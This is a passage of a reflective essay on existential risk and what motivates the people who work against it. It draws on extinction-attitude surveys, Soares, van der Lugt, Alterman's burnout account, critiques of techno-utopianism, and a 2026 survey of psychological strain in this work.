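Participants who did better on a test of whether people stop to check their first answer were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might reach this judgement if they reflected carefully. That is possible, but the reminder drew attention to only one consideration. A reminder that a long future could contain terrible suffering might have had the opposite effect. A judgement that most people reach after reflection could also still be mistaken. The experiment shows that many participants first answered without considering something Parfit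 thought decisive. That is a reason to distrust those answers, but it doesn't establish that he was right.

### People already committed to the cause

Schubert and colleagues recruited their last group through a newsletter and social media groups connected with existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. All 71 had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 35 of 37 in the utopia version. The difference between the versions was not statistically significant, so these people didn't seem to need a description of a wonderful future to see extinction that way. Perhaps they already expected one or knew Parfit's argument.

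Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key motivator for people who devote themselves to preventing extinction. People could also pick it up after they join. A man who joins out of fear for his children will soon hear about Parfit's two wars from his new colleagues, and may come to agree. The sample was also small, young and 86% non-female, and recruiting through these channels would probably miss many campaigners for nuclear disarmament.

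Still, the answers don't suggest that most of the group expected a worthless future. People who expected one would have little reason to think that the deaths of the last 20% made the greater difference. We can't tell from this question what the group thought of the world as it is now.

### Do people want more happy lives?

A person can consistently find extinction uniquely bad without thinking that adding happy people makes the world better. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked directly about adding people.

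In one study, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neutral, at 0 on a scale from −100 to +100. They then rated how adding one more person would change the world, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.1 for adding someone at +100 and 3.1 for adding someone at −100. On average, participants rejected the neutrality intuition and thought adding a blissful person was about as good as adding a miserable one was bad.

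A second study, with 369 Americans, found the same symmetry, and also found that people cared more about the newcomer when the world was otherwise empty. Participants rated adding a happy person at 5.6 for an empty world and 4.7 for a world of ten billion neutral people. Caviola and colleagues suggest that some participants were thinking about averages, because one person can transform the average of an empty world but hardly changes the average of ten billion. The design doesn't settle this, since a newcomer at +100 raises both the average and the total in a neutral world. The wording may matter too. When participants in the 2019 survey were simply asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.5, much closer to the midpoint.

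Participants didn't want the number of happy people to grow without limit either. Another 402 Americans compared pairs of happy civilisations that would last for millions of years, with plenty of room and resources. They preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000, and slightly preferred ten million to one million, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. In Bostrom's arithmetic, by contrast, every additional life counts as much as the one before. A separate group of 387 considered *unhappy* civilisations, and their median ideal size was 100 people, which is hard to make sense of because the obvious answer is none.

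Caviola and colleagues also asked what percentage of people in a world must be happy for it to be better that the world exists than that it doesn't. When happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture, the average answer was 76%. Taken literally, this means that a world where nearly one person in four feels tortured can be better than no world, but it seems unlikely that every participant pictured that. When both feelings were mild and equally intense, the average fell to 62%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%.

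These thresholds matter for pessimism about the present. Suppose two people agree that 55% of lives are mildly happy and 45% are mildly unhappy. If one requires 51% of lives to be happy and the other requires 62%, the first will call the world good on balance and the second will call it bad. They disagree only because the second gives more weight to suffering.

### One priority among several

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that people mostly don't put preventing extinction first, even when they think it is bad and fairly likely. Its five studies were run in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024, so the answers predate the most recent advances in AI.

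About two-thirds of participants in each country said extinction within the next century would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. The American participants' strongest reasons for calling it bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. These reasons resemble several motives philosophers have defended, and none requires a low opinion of the world.

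When the researchers asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. A different group of 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues. On average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes, though individual rankings varied more for extinction than for any other issue.

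People don't seem to lack pessimism about the risk. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%, though the difference between the samples was not statistically significant. But participants said the chance would have to be higher for prevention to become the top priority, with medians of 30% in the American sample and 40% in the Chinese sample.

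Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. Half of a sample of 1,000 Americans first considered a threat to a city of one million, which was meant to make the scale of extinction more vivid. This cut the median chance they required from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare than the other half did. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value reasoning didn't change people's priorities either, though it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

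Both experiments measured priorities on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring another issue) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention). The comparison group in the first experiment averaged +0.5. Two months later, the untrained participants in the second averaged −0.7 on much the same question. So whether people favour extinction prevention or another issue seems to depend on the sample, or on what they read just beforehand.

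These are all answers to hypothetical questions, and people gave up nothing by choosing one option over another. Coleman and colleagues didn't test whether a description of a good future would change people's priorities, and Schubert and colleagues didn't test whether it would lead anyone to donate money or change jobs. People may also doubt that they can do much themselves. When Americans rated how far different groups could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave governments 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0. Someone with that view might be horrified by the loss of a wonderful future and still leave it to the government to prevent it.

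## Soares's Replacing Guilt: a dark view of the world as a source of drive

A person can think extinction would be terrible and still do nothing about it. *Replacing Guilt*, a long series of essays by Nate Soares, is about where the drive to act can come from. Soares is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Much of his own drive comes from looking hard at how bad things are.

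The series *Replacing guilt* (Soares, writing as So8res, 2015) starts with people who are motivated by guilt. Soares describes some who watch television for hours, feel awful, and throw themselves into work the next day. Others feel guilty whenever they stop working before they collapse. He considers guilt an unhealthy and inefficient motive, and says it is common among effective altruists.

Soares grants that guilt is useful when it helps people notice they are on the wrong path. But if a pandemic researcher already does all she sensibly can, feeling guilty about the hours she sleeps only wears her out. Soares would like her to work because she wants the world to be different. The early essays in his series *Replacing Guilt* encourage readers to find something they care about, stop relying on the word "should", and accept that they have human limits. He then asks them to face what he calls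 the dark world.

### From guilt to resolve

Soares first prepares readers for despair. He says that staying in bed and ignoring your email is one more response to the situation, with merits and drawbacks, though many people treat it as a way of not choosing anything. Sometimes it is what a person needs to recover. By becoming unable to despair, he means carrying on even when you feel helpless, which can include curling up for an evening and going back to work the next day.

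The next step is to see the dark world, which Soares thinks people avoid through "tolerification", or inventing reasons why something bad is acceptable. The fox in the fable does this when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Soares also imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who learn that a few thousand dollars can save a life. Bob protests that lives are sacred and refuses to think about prices. Alice accepts the price and concludes that lives were never worth very much. Neither accepts both that a life is almost priceless and that saving one costs so little.

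Soares thinks cynicism can be another escape, because cruelty and neglect are easier to tolerate if you never expected anything better from people. A low opinion of humanity can therefore make it easier to do nothing.

To break the habit, Soares suggests asking "what if" questions. A man who has failed a job interview can ask what he would do if he really did lack the skills, without yet admitting that he lacks them. He might practise more, or apply for many more jobs and expect to be rejected for most of them. Someone worried about nuclear war could similarly ask what she would do if nobody competent were in charge.

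Seen this way, the world may offer only bad options. Soares imagines trying to end extreme poverty when at least a million people will die of preventable diseases whatever he does. He would first look for a better option and ask for help. If he found none, he would choose whatever saved the most lives and try not to suffer over the choice. He suggests comparing the available options with each other rather than with how things ought to be, because people who compare them with how things ought to be will always find something to feel guilty about.

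Soares's approach doesn't require a gloomy temper. He jokes that people carry a "grim-o-meter" and feel obliged to match it to the state of the world. But the meter has only about seven settings, and in a world with billions of people, wars, epidemics and a civilisation heading towards self-destruction, an accurate reading would always be at the maximum. He recommends being grim when the work demands it and playful or relaxed at other times, so that someone can think about the world's horrors, resolve to do something about them, and then enjoy a picnic.

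Soares thinks people can turn painful feelings into resolve. When people pass a beggar, some look away, some blame the politicians they dislike, and others feel guilty. Soares suggests staying with the pain and taking it as a reminder that the world needs changing. He may still walk on, because other work comes first, but he doesn't tell himself that the beggar isn't worth helping. Seeing suffering makes him more determined, and he considers this a sturdier motive than guilt.

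### What "not colorless" adds

Soares has watched friends look at the world's suffering, feel too small to change it, and slide from hopelessness into thinking that nothing matters. He answers that even a dark world has good in it. About 150,000 people die every day, but children also laugh, and somewhere a person is making her first close friend in ten years. A dead universe would contain no suffering, and he doubts that seeing it would make anyone despair. He concludes that if our world makes you despair, it must contain something worth saving.

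Philosophical work on despair supports part of this. *Despair* (2025) argues that people in despair still desire the thing they despair of, and Han-Pile (2025), in *Guises of Despair*, argues that people despair because they cannot stop desiring something they consider very valuable. But they may only want something bad to stop. A man in incurable pain can despair of relief without thinking that anything around him is worth saving. *Despair* also treats passivity as a key feature of despair, which would make despair a poor source of energy unless people could turn it into something else, as Soares hopes.

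Whether anger at the world's evils gives people a reason to want humanity to continue depends on which evils they have in mind. Death is usually bad because the life it ends would have been worth living. Soares also minds that the world turns bright eleven-year-olds into bitter adults, which would be no loss if curiosity and kindness had no value. Anyone angry about these things thinks something in human life is good, and so has a reason to want humanity to survive. But torture would be bad even if nothing else had any value. Anger about torture gives people a reason to end it, which extinction would also do.

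Soares finds the world intolerable because it could be so much better, which can be true whether or not life is good on balance. He doesn't quite say that the world is bad on balance, and his motive doesn't depend on it. His motive does require particular evils, some way to reduce them, and something good that could take their place.

Pessimism can also motivate work without justifying it. A biologist might be driven to build an early-warning system for pandemics by her belief that the world is a dreadful place, but the system is worth building because of the lives it will let people lead. If she later decided that life was better than she had thought, she might feel less driven, even though the case for her work would be stronger.

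Soares's concern for humanity's survival has the same structure. He believes humanity's future could be astronomically good and is in danger. These beliefs justify trying to prevent a catastrophe, while the dark view helps him keep at it. The beliefs and the dark view could favor different problems, because a person who relies on anger may choose the problem that upsets her most, and human extinction has no victims yet for her to see. His advice to compare options partly guards against this. He lets the beggar strengthen his resolve, but asks which action seems most likely to lead to "a future full of light" before deciding what to do.

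### Van der Lugt: acting without expecting to win

Soares writes that "we will be measured only by what actually happens". The St Andrews philosopher Mara van der Lugt, in *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), a book mainly about climate activism, asks people to work for change without expecting anything from it except the knowledge that they did what morality required. She thinks people should avoid fatalism or self-serving resignation, and that pessimism involves neither.

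Van der Lugt names two kinds of hope, green and blue, after the colours of two versions of George Frederic Watts's painting *Hope*, made in 1885 and 1886. Rochelle (2025) explains in *Espérer à l'ère de la crise climatique* that green hope relies on confidence that things will turn out well. When the odds are bad, a person with only green hope has to deceive herself or despair. Blue hope relies on a sense that "it had to be done". Van der Lugt's most striking example is the Jewish uprising in the Warsaw ghetto in 1943. New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness* quotes her view that justice, dignity and solidarity justified the revolt, even though victory was out of reach.

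"Hopeful pessimism" is coherent because people can hope for something without being hopeful about it, as *On Hope and Despair (Part I)* points out. A patient can hope to see her daughter graduate while thinking she probably won't.

Of the four pessimisms, van der Lugt chiefly defends pessimism about success. She argues that people can believe they will probably fail and still have good reason to act. Her hopeful pessimist also takes a dark view of the present and the future, but needn't believe that life is bad on balance or that extinction is likely. In an earlier essay, *Pessimism*, she says that most philosophical pessimists expect nothing of the future, which is different from expecting the worst. Someone who expects nothing hasn't concluded that her efforts will probably fail.

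The same essay describes an older and harsher pessimism about life itself. The philosopher Pierre Bayle claimed that one hour of real suffering could outweigh five or six comfortable days. At that rate, a life that was comfortable for 99% of its hours and miserable for the rest would be bad on balance. Van der Lugt makes the more modest claim that happiness is closed to some people, and that telling them it is in their own hands adds guilt to their suffering. This could be true even if most lives go well.

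### Is it rational to fight a lost cause?

*Hope Without God?*, a critical review of the book in First Things, objects that activists who believe it is too late to meaningfully limit global warming are engaged in a futile effort, and that their hope is irrational unless they secretly believe they might succeed.

Van der Lugt can reply that a campaign may fail in its main aim and still spare some people. Even after the climate passes a point of no return, there will be suffering to prevent. This reply is less useful for extinction, which is closer to all or nothing. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone, building another interceptor would be pointless, and people who still wanted to act out of solidarity would do better to comfort each other.

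A small chance is different from none, though. Suppose engineers could raise the chance of deflecting the asteroid from 2% to 3%. They would still almost certainly fail, but with eight billion people alive, their work would save 80 million lives in expectation. The reason to try is clear without any special kind of hope, though blue hope might help the engineers keep working when they expect to fail.

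Rochelle raises a different problem with calling pessimism a virtue. Reading the evidence pessimistically is ordinary reasoning and hardly a virtue, while a commitment to expecting the worst whatever the evidence gives up the clear sight that van der Lugt admires. Rochelle suggests treating pessimism as a group of virtues, including courage and intellectual honesty. That seems the better interpretation, and it means nobody should make a forecast darker just to work harder. Soares would have to agree, because someone who exaggerates the danger so that fear keeps her busy is deceiving herself as much as the fox did.

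### Who can use it, and does it work?

A person who practises noticing horrors might give them more and more weight until, like Benatar, she thought it would be better for humanity to die out. Soares could answer that she had stopped seeing what is good in the world. This is a fair answer for someone who can still see it, but most of his exercises train people to notice what is wrong, and a reader who did only those might need more than one reminder of what is good.

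Van der Lugt faces a similar difficulty, since a duty to prevent suffering gives nobody a reason to refuse Temkin's pill. Her best reply draws on her view of grief, because people would mourn a future only if they thought it had some worth. According to Rochelle, she thinks that mourning a future people had hoped to protect helps them see its value and save what they still can.

The approach also doesn't suit everyone. Soares warns that the dark-world essays may be unhelpful to people who respond to new difficulties with despair. *On 'On Caring'*, a sympathetic response to another of his essays, praises his appeal to do good but doesn't endorse many of the intuitions behind it, and adds that deep-seated values seem hard to change. Some people with similar aims say they are motivated by how wonderful the future could be and have to make an effort to think about its horrors. Soares can accept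 all this because he offers tools and claims only that they work for him.

Van der Lugt can reply, as Soares cannot, that if the work has to be done, cheerful people have to do it too, whatever gets them started. But Soares spends a group of essays trying to free readers from this sense of obligation. A person who already feels guilty for sleeping could easily hear "it had to be done" as one more demand. Van der Lugt would not want that, since she strongly objects to making suffering people feel guilty, but her account is more open to that reading than his.

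She also argues that optimistic campaigners need successes to keep them going, so they are "quick to burn up, quick to burn out", while pessimists can carry on without successes. Optimists such as Noam Chomsky worry that pessimists will give up. Evidence about how people behave could decide between these predictions.

Stuart (2020), in *Radical Hope*, drew on interviews with 25 British activists from the climate movement Extinction Rebellion and on other activists' published work. Stuart found signs of a hope based on doing what is right in the moment, without attachment to a particular result. This fits van der Lugt's description well, but the study relies on the activists' own accounts of their motives and doesn't show whether people who expected to win would have given up sooner. A better test would record what new campaigners expected and then check who was still active five years later.

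Soares draws mostly on his own experience and that of people he has met, and he tells readers that tools they devise themselves are often more useful than ones they are given. If optimists turn out to have greater stamina, that would weaken van der Lugt's argument more than his, because she recommends pessimism partly for its staying power. It would not affect her claim that the work is right whatever the odds.

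## Alterman's break with world-saving: objections to the stance and replies

A person who takes "it had to be done" as an order may never feel released from it. Tyler Alterman, an early organiser in the effective altruism movement, lived that way for years, and in a 2022 essay he describes how it ended in a long depression. He had adopted what might be called the world-saving stance, in which you treat saving the world as your own task and rank all your other aims below it. People can work to prevent a catastrophe without taking this stance, so an objection to the stance isn't necessarily an objection to the work.

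### One aim above all the others

Alterman didn't start from a bleak view of life. He calls his younger self the happiest person he knew. He lived in New York, wrote songs for his friends, danced until morning to Balkan brass, and studied cognitive science only because it fascinated him. It troubled him that billions of people had nothing like this. In 2013 he discovered the philosopher Peter Singer, and he later moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to help build the movement.

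An article that expressed prices in children's lives had persuaded Alterman. It assumed that $800 could save a child, so anyone who bought an $800 laptop had let a child die. Alterman extended this to time. He could raise $800 in about the two hours it takes to watch a film, so he concluded that watching one made him a murderer. At GiveWell's figure of $5,000 per life, he could have raised only about a sixth of the money needed to save a child in those two hours, but that would have done little to reassure him.

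Alterman began working 12 to 14 hours a day, weekends included. He stopped making art, seeing old friends and phoning his mother, and gave up his hope of becoming a father. He cared about new acquaintances only for their talents, money or connections. Although he had a rule against lying, he sometimes misled people when he thought it might serve the greater good. He asked the article's author for a sequel about the harm done by wasting time. The author declined, and warned him that nobody can do only effective things without going crazy.

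After a couple of years he began to tire. He heard that even Elon Musk made time for fun, so he let films, poems and friends back into his life, but only as maintenance. While dancing by a lake in Oakland, he wondered how to dance usefully. None of his old pleasures refreshed him any more. He spent most of 2018 to 2021 lying on mattresses, and at times he wanted to die. He tried therapy, medication and exercise, but feared they might work, because if he recovered he would have to turn himself back into a tool.

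Alterman blames a philosophical mistake for all this. One reader pointed out that Alterman also had a mysterious gut illness. Alterman replied that the burnout and depression began about nine months before the illness, though it then made everything much worse. He may be right, but it is hard for anyone to know the causes of their own depression.

### Where the obligation came from

Alterman thinks his mistake was to believe in an outside authority that required him to help without limit. He asked who would punish him if he stopped, and found no god, law of physics or social rule that would. Then he changed Singer's example, in which you can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond by ruining your clothes. In Alterman's version, the universe has already declared you a good person whatever you do, and he asks whether you would still want to save the child. He would, and 96% of the 697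 people who answered his Twitter poll said they would too, though his followers are not a random sample. He decided that he had been forcing himself to do something he already wanted to do.

This doesn't show that the obligation was unreal. Alterman was looking for someone to enforce it, but most people think it would be wrong to let the child drown even if nobody ever found out. He would have done better to ask how much the obligation demands. Chappell's point about kidneys also applies, since a life's great value doesn't mean that other people must give up everything to save it.

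Once Alterman saw helping as something he wanted, he could set it beside the other things he wanted for their own sake, such as love, music and dancing. He compares them to food and sleep, since a person needs both and nobody gives up sleep for good on the grounds that eating matters more. He had tried to stop wanting to help and couldn't, any more than he could stop loving music. He now imagines a neighbourhood in which friends help one another with children, art and ambitious projects for the world. A visiting conference on alternatives to meat might bring new partners to a tango class there. He admits he is still working this part out, and an evening of tango will sometimes take time from other things.

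Several readers doubted that the conflict goes away so easily. One thought Alterman had been right during his worst years, because if his own experiences matter no more than anyone else's, he should rest only as much as he needs to keep helping. Alterman answered that his wish to help is also one of his desires, and that he sees no reason to call the others base. This reply works for someone who shares his view of morality, but someone who believes in an impartial duty could still say that the duty outranks those desires.

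Another reader worried that the most useful career open to someone might do hundreds of times as much good as a pleasant alternative, while no set of friends is hundreds of times better than another. Anyone who trades usefulness against friendship at a fixed rate will let usefulness decide everything. But people don't value friendship at a fixed rate. A woman with plenty of friends might hardly notice missing a dinner for work, but if she hasn't seen a friend for a year, the next dinner matters much more to her.

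A third reader suspected that altruism was still the underlying motive. People who have burned out often say that music and friendship make them better altruists, which treats these things as a means to doing good. This reader thought that to value other things for their own sake, you have to accept that you may do less good. That seems right. Alterman says that he does better work when he enjoys it for its own sake, but a person who has really given up the stance would keep some of her evenings free even if this turned out to be false.

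### When time may be short

Alterman concedes in a note that his advice may suit only people who think of improving the world as a marathon. Those who expect a catastrophe within a few years might still approve of burning out the most dedicated workers. In 2022 he didn't expect AI to reach human-level general intelligence that soon. Others take early dates seriously. In an interview about the strains of this work, recorded in June 2026 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez describes close friends falling out over questions such as whether superintelligent AI is two years away or twenty.

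Whether overwork produces more in total depends on when the crisis comes. Suppose one researcher works 90 hours a week for two years and then collapses, while another works 45 hours a week for as long as necessary. In years of 50 working weeks, the first works 9,000 hours in total and the second works 2,250 a year. The first will have done a third more work than the second if the crisis comes after three years, but a third less if it comes after six. Even this overstates the first researcher's output, because it counts the ninetieth hour of the week as equal to the tenth.

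She also has to know the date and know that she is working on the right thing. One of Alterman's readers expected advanced AI soon, but thought people were still so unsure what would help that they needed time to read and think. Another argued that steady focus would be better than panic even on the night before a disaster.

Short timelines can therefore justify a period of sacrifice, as an earthquake justifies a surgeon in working through the night. But the surgeon can still value her children for their own sake, and people who make sacrifices to reduce existential risk don't have to value the rest of their lives only as a means to that work.

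### Does "saving the world" imply that it is doomed?

The forum writer who summed up talk of existential risk as "doom" would rather people spoke of "building a better future". The writer thinks that only the most self-assured people would claim they could save a doomed world, and that it is hard to see what track record would qualify them. Sceptics may also suspect that the rescuers are an elite protecting its own position.

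People usually rescue something because it is in danger but not doomed. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century thinks humanity will probably avoid one. Rescuers also don't always have special qualifications. Arkhipov had no record of saving the world and was on the Soviet submarine only by chance. "Building a better future" can also be the wrong description. Engineers who deflect an asteroid preserve the world as it is, which is what someone who acts out of attachment to it wants.

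The complaint about self-assurance is stronger. If 10,000 people together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and each contributes equally, each lowers it by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, which is a very large result for one career. But a person who thinks she is saving the world has still overestimated her share a millionfold, a mistake she can correct without changing her job.

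### Which world?

The writer Venkatesh Rao, who says he isn't a world-saving type, finds it easier to see what would-be saviours fear than what they hope to save. He asked people on two social networks what they had in mind and used the answers to sort saviours into four kinds. Some want to preserve a civilisation, such as the West, and imagine its end as a landscape of ruins. Patriots want a stable order of nations, usually with their own near the top. Cosmopolitans want to keep modern knowledge and technology. Those he calls Gaians want to protect the living planet, sometimes by getting rid of humans.

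These aims can clash badly. People may see those outside their own world as part of the threat to it, and Rao notes that a desire to save one world sometimes comes with a genocidal wish to destroy another. He adds that failing to save a world rarely means the end of everything. Indigenous societies that nobody saved mostly shrank to remnants within other worlds, and the planet survived.

If the threat is human extinction, though, most of Rao's saviours can work together without settling their differences. Civilisations, nations and laboratories all need people, so of the four saviours, only the Gaians could be content with a world without humans. Spencer Greenberg, the guest in Rodriguez's interview for 80,000 Hours, argues that nearly everything people value would end with humanity, except such things as nature or, for some believers, the spiritual. This resembles Leech's argument that almost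 any value gives people a reason to reduce existential risk, and it has the same limits.

It works less well for disasters that leave survivors. A war that destroyed Europe and North America might end the world as a defender of the West understands it, but a Gaian might see the end of one more human society. People who say they want to save the world from such a war should be able to say what they would be saving.

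Rao also finds it somewhat incoherent to care about a world made up only of people alive today, because they will all die anyway. That can't be right, because a 20-year-old woman who dies in a nuclear war may lose sixty years of life, and she can reasonably object to this even though she would have died eventually.

### Who decides what counts as a rescue?

Whoever defines the good future strongly influences which dangers receive money and attention. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a small, unrepresentative group has dominated the study of existential risk. The group's outlook, which they call "techno-utopian", combines total utilitarianism, a strong form of longtermism, and transhumanism (the view that it is valuable for humans to develop into radically enhanced beings).

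Cremer and Kemp object in particular to Bostrom's claim that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest achievable level of control over nature. By this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a nuclear war that killed everyone. They suspect that few people would accept this. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

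Ord hoped to postpone such disputes. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. Their example is AI, where *The Precipice* recommends research on making very advanced systems safe rather than delaying them or putting them under democratic control. Someone who hopes technology will transform human life may see delay as the danger, while others may think it reckless to build the systems at all.

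This criticism doesn't weaken the case for preventing a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may still be true, and they think most people would agree that extinction should be avoided. Coleman and colleagues' surveys in the United States and China support the second claim. The criticism does count against treating a slow-growing but contented civilisation as a catastrophe on the authority of a few researchers.

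People who agree about extinction can disagree about which measures are justified to prevent it. Bostrom has discussed protecting humanity through constant surveillance of everyone, which some would accept and others would find appalling. Cremer and Kemp want the public to deliberate about such choices, and they suggest studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. Shulman and Thornley's promise to respect the budget voters will accept is a step in this direction. The world-saving stance makes such a promise harder to keep, because someone who ranks saving the world above everything else has little reason to respect a vote against it.

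### The 2026 survey

Alterman suspected that experiences like his were common among the most devoted effective altruists. In 2026 Clearer Thinking, Greenberg's organisation, surveyed people about the psychological challenges of trying to solve large problems. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were about 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that 68% of respondents had trouble switching off after work, 59% had some experience of burnout and 56% felt guilt. The median respondent picked six problems from a list. 52% said these problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. One respondent said that the need in the world is practically unlimited, so people almost never feel they have done enough.

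These percentages probably don't describe the field as a whole. Clearer Thinking asked for volunteers and told them the subject was psychological challenges, which would attract people who had some to report, though the most exhausted may not have replied. Even in a random sample of 80, chance alone could move a figure like 68% by about ten points either way. The invitation also covered climate change, animal welfare and global health as well as existential risk, and was open to people who had already left such work.

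Greenberg says the basic questions were whether people experienced challenges, how large they were, what they were like and what had helped. None of these is about whether respondents thought life was bad or the future bleak. The nearest result is the 29% who reported depression or hopelessness, which the survey combined. A person can also feel hopeless about her own efforts while thinking life is wonderful. The survey therefore can't show whether a dark view of the world leads people into this work or makes the work harder to bear. A couple of respondents complained that they had no way to say the work had improved their mental health. They had felt hopeless before, and having something to do helped.

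### The danger or the job?

In a forum discussion of the survey, one participant suggested that the strain might have little to do with the end of the world. Young academics also work long hours and compete for status and for a few secure jobs. The participant had used a chatbot to find studies of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers:

| Problem | 2026 survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
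| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for the job | 60% | 42% had frequent thoughts of this kind |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% and 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder, in two studies |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely, during Covid |
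| Depression | 29%, including hopelessness | 24% and 27% had symptoms of depression, in two studies |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving over their mental health |

The questions differ too much for an exact comparison. A student can worry about work–life balance and still switch off at night, and ordinary worry isn't a symptom of an anxiety disorder. But the figures are close enough to cast doubt on the idea that only the fate of humanity could cause so much strain. The participant added that this idea is flattering, because it makes people's distress a sign of how important their work is.

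Another participant answered that academia is unusually bad for mental health, with low pay, too many doctorates and little job security. AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if its workers are struggling just as much, the subject itself may be the cause. The first participant replied that many AI safety workers also lack job security. One projection for 2026 was 2,000 to 2,500 places on AI safety research fellowships, many lasting only a few months, while a 2025 estimate was the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time jobs at AI safety organisations. Both figures are rough, and the first counts places over a year while the second counts jobs at a single time, but they suggest that AI safety workers may share some of academics' ordinary worries.

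The discussion doesn't rule out either job insecurity or the danger people work on as a cause. Clearer Thinking could learn more by comparing people in equally secure jobs who work on different problems. If a pandemic researcher on a permanent contract slept worse than someone distributing bed nets on similar terms, the danger would seem to be part of the cause.

Neither result would show that the work isn't worth doing. Miners and surgeons have stressful jobs, which is a reason to improve their conditions. The strain counts against the work only to the extent that it makes people less effective or harms them more than the work can justify.

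### Greenberg on fear and guilt

Rodriguez told Greenberg that constant fear seemed to her the correct response to a danger this large. A therapist might ask an anxious patient to weigh the evidence for her fears, but Greenberg thinks this fails with people who have already studied the evidence and found it frightening. He prefers a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns, in which you choose where to set a dial that controls how much fear you feel. Rodriguez immediately said she would turn hers far down, though not to zero.

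She answers by separating the size of a danger from the amount of fear that helps people deal with it. Greenberg compares constant alarm to an athlete who trains at full effort every day and gets injured. He also warns against following every piece of bad news. A friend of his flies regularly but is still terrified, because he checks the weather obsessively and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he never learns that flying is safe even when he doesn't check. As Rodriguez pointed out, existential risks may be more dangerous than flying, but reading about them at midnight doesn't reduce them. Greenberg gets one news story a day, and suggests that people in AI choose a few sources they trust and ignore the rest.

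He recommends accepting that the worst may happen without giving up. A patient who will probably die within a year can stop telling herself that this can't be happening and still take every treatment that might save her. He thinks anyone who is certain that humanity is doomed is overconfident, and that a small chance of success gives people something to work for.

He largely agrees with Soares about guilt. He borrows a distinction between "dirty fuel", meaning motives such as harsh self-criticism, and "clean fuel", such as curiosity or pleasure in doing good. People are afraid to give up dirty fuel because it often works for a while, so he suggests trying other motives on small tasks first. For example, Rodriguez might want to study a subject partly because she fears looking ignorant. If she also finds it interesting, she could choose a project that lets her enjoy it.

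Greenberg's approach to competing aims, which he calls valuism, resembles Alterman's. It begins with working out which things you value for their own sake. When two of them conflict, he considers variations of the case, such as whether you would lie to a friend about his terrible play to spare him a month of despair, or whether you would invent five minutes of detailed praise. Your answers to the easy cases help you find your position on the hard one. He thinks you feel a stronger pull toward values you have neglected, and that this is one cause of burnout.

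Valuism includes the claim that "you should" means nothing unless it refers to some goal. Greenberg admits that many philosophers disagree, but people can use most of his advice without accepting the claim. Even someone who believes in a strict duty to humanity has to carry it out with a human mind, and she deceives herself if she says she sees her friends only to stay productive.

His advice rests mainly on experience and on therapies for other problems, and he was promoting a self-help book. Respondents who had tried therapy, medication, or talking to friends and family were especially likely to say these had helped them most. That is modest evidence, since people who recover often credit whatever they were doing at the time.

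### Wanting to be the one

Rodriguez remembers feeling a kind of high when she first believed in existential risk. She felt she had learned something true and important that few others took seriously, and the ideas were as absorbing as good science fiction. Greenberg thinks this is common, because people love special knowledge, and knowledge about the fate of the world also gives them a purpose and a community.

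The attraction of knowing about a hidden danger gives people a reason to check their beliefs, because anyone who enjoys it may overestimate the danger. That bias could affect the case for the work as well as the stance. But the attraction doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. The superforecasters of 2022 were not chosen for their commitment to the cause, and even their median estimate of the risk was 1%.

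Status matters too. Rodriguez had told herself that she worked long hours purely to do good, but on reflection she also wanted her manager and colleagues to admire her. She traced some of her guilt to a belief that she might be one of the few people who could make the difference. She thinks that, realistically, she is one contributor, and a few extra hours a week won't decide the outcome. That view is awkward to hold at an organisation that urges people to be ambitious. Greenberg doesn't think she has to stop feeling special, since the feeling can give people the confidence to attempt difficult things. But he imagines three people at Singer's pond knocking one another over because each wants to be the one who saves the child.

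A person can test her motives by supposing that a stranger removes the danger tomorrow. If she was working for her children, or for the choirs of the next century, she should be delighted, even if she loses her job. If she feels mostly disappointment, she may have cared more about being the rescuer than about people being safe.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill asked himself a similar question as a young man, and Alterman recommends his account of it to people in despair. Mill had made reforming the world his whole aim in life. One day he asked whether he would be happy if every change he hoped for came about at once. He realised he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for. He slowly recovered by finding pleasure again in sunshine, books, conversation and music, and he went on working for the public good.
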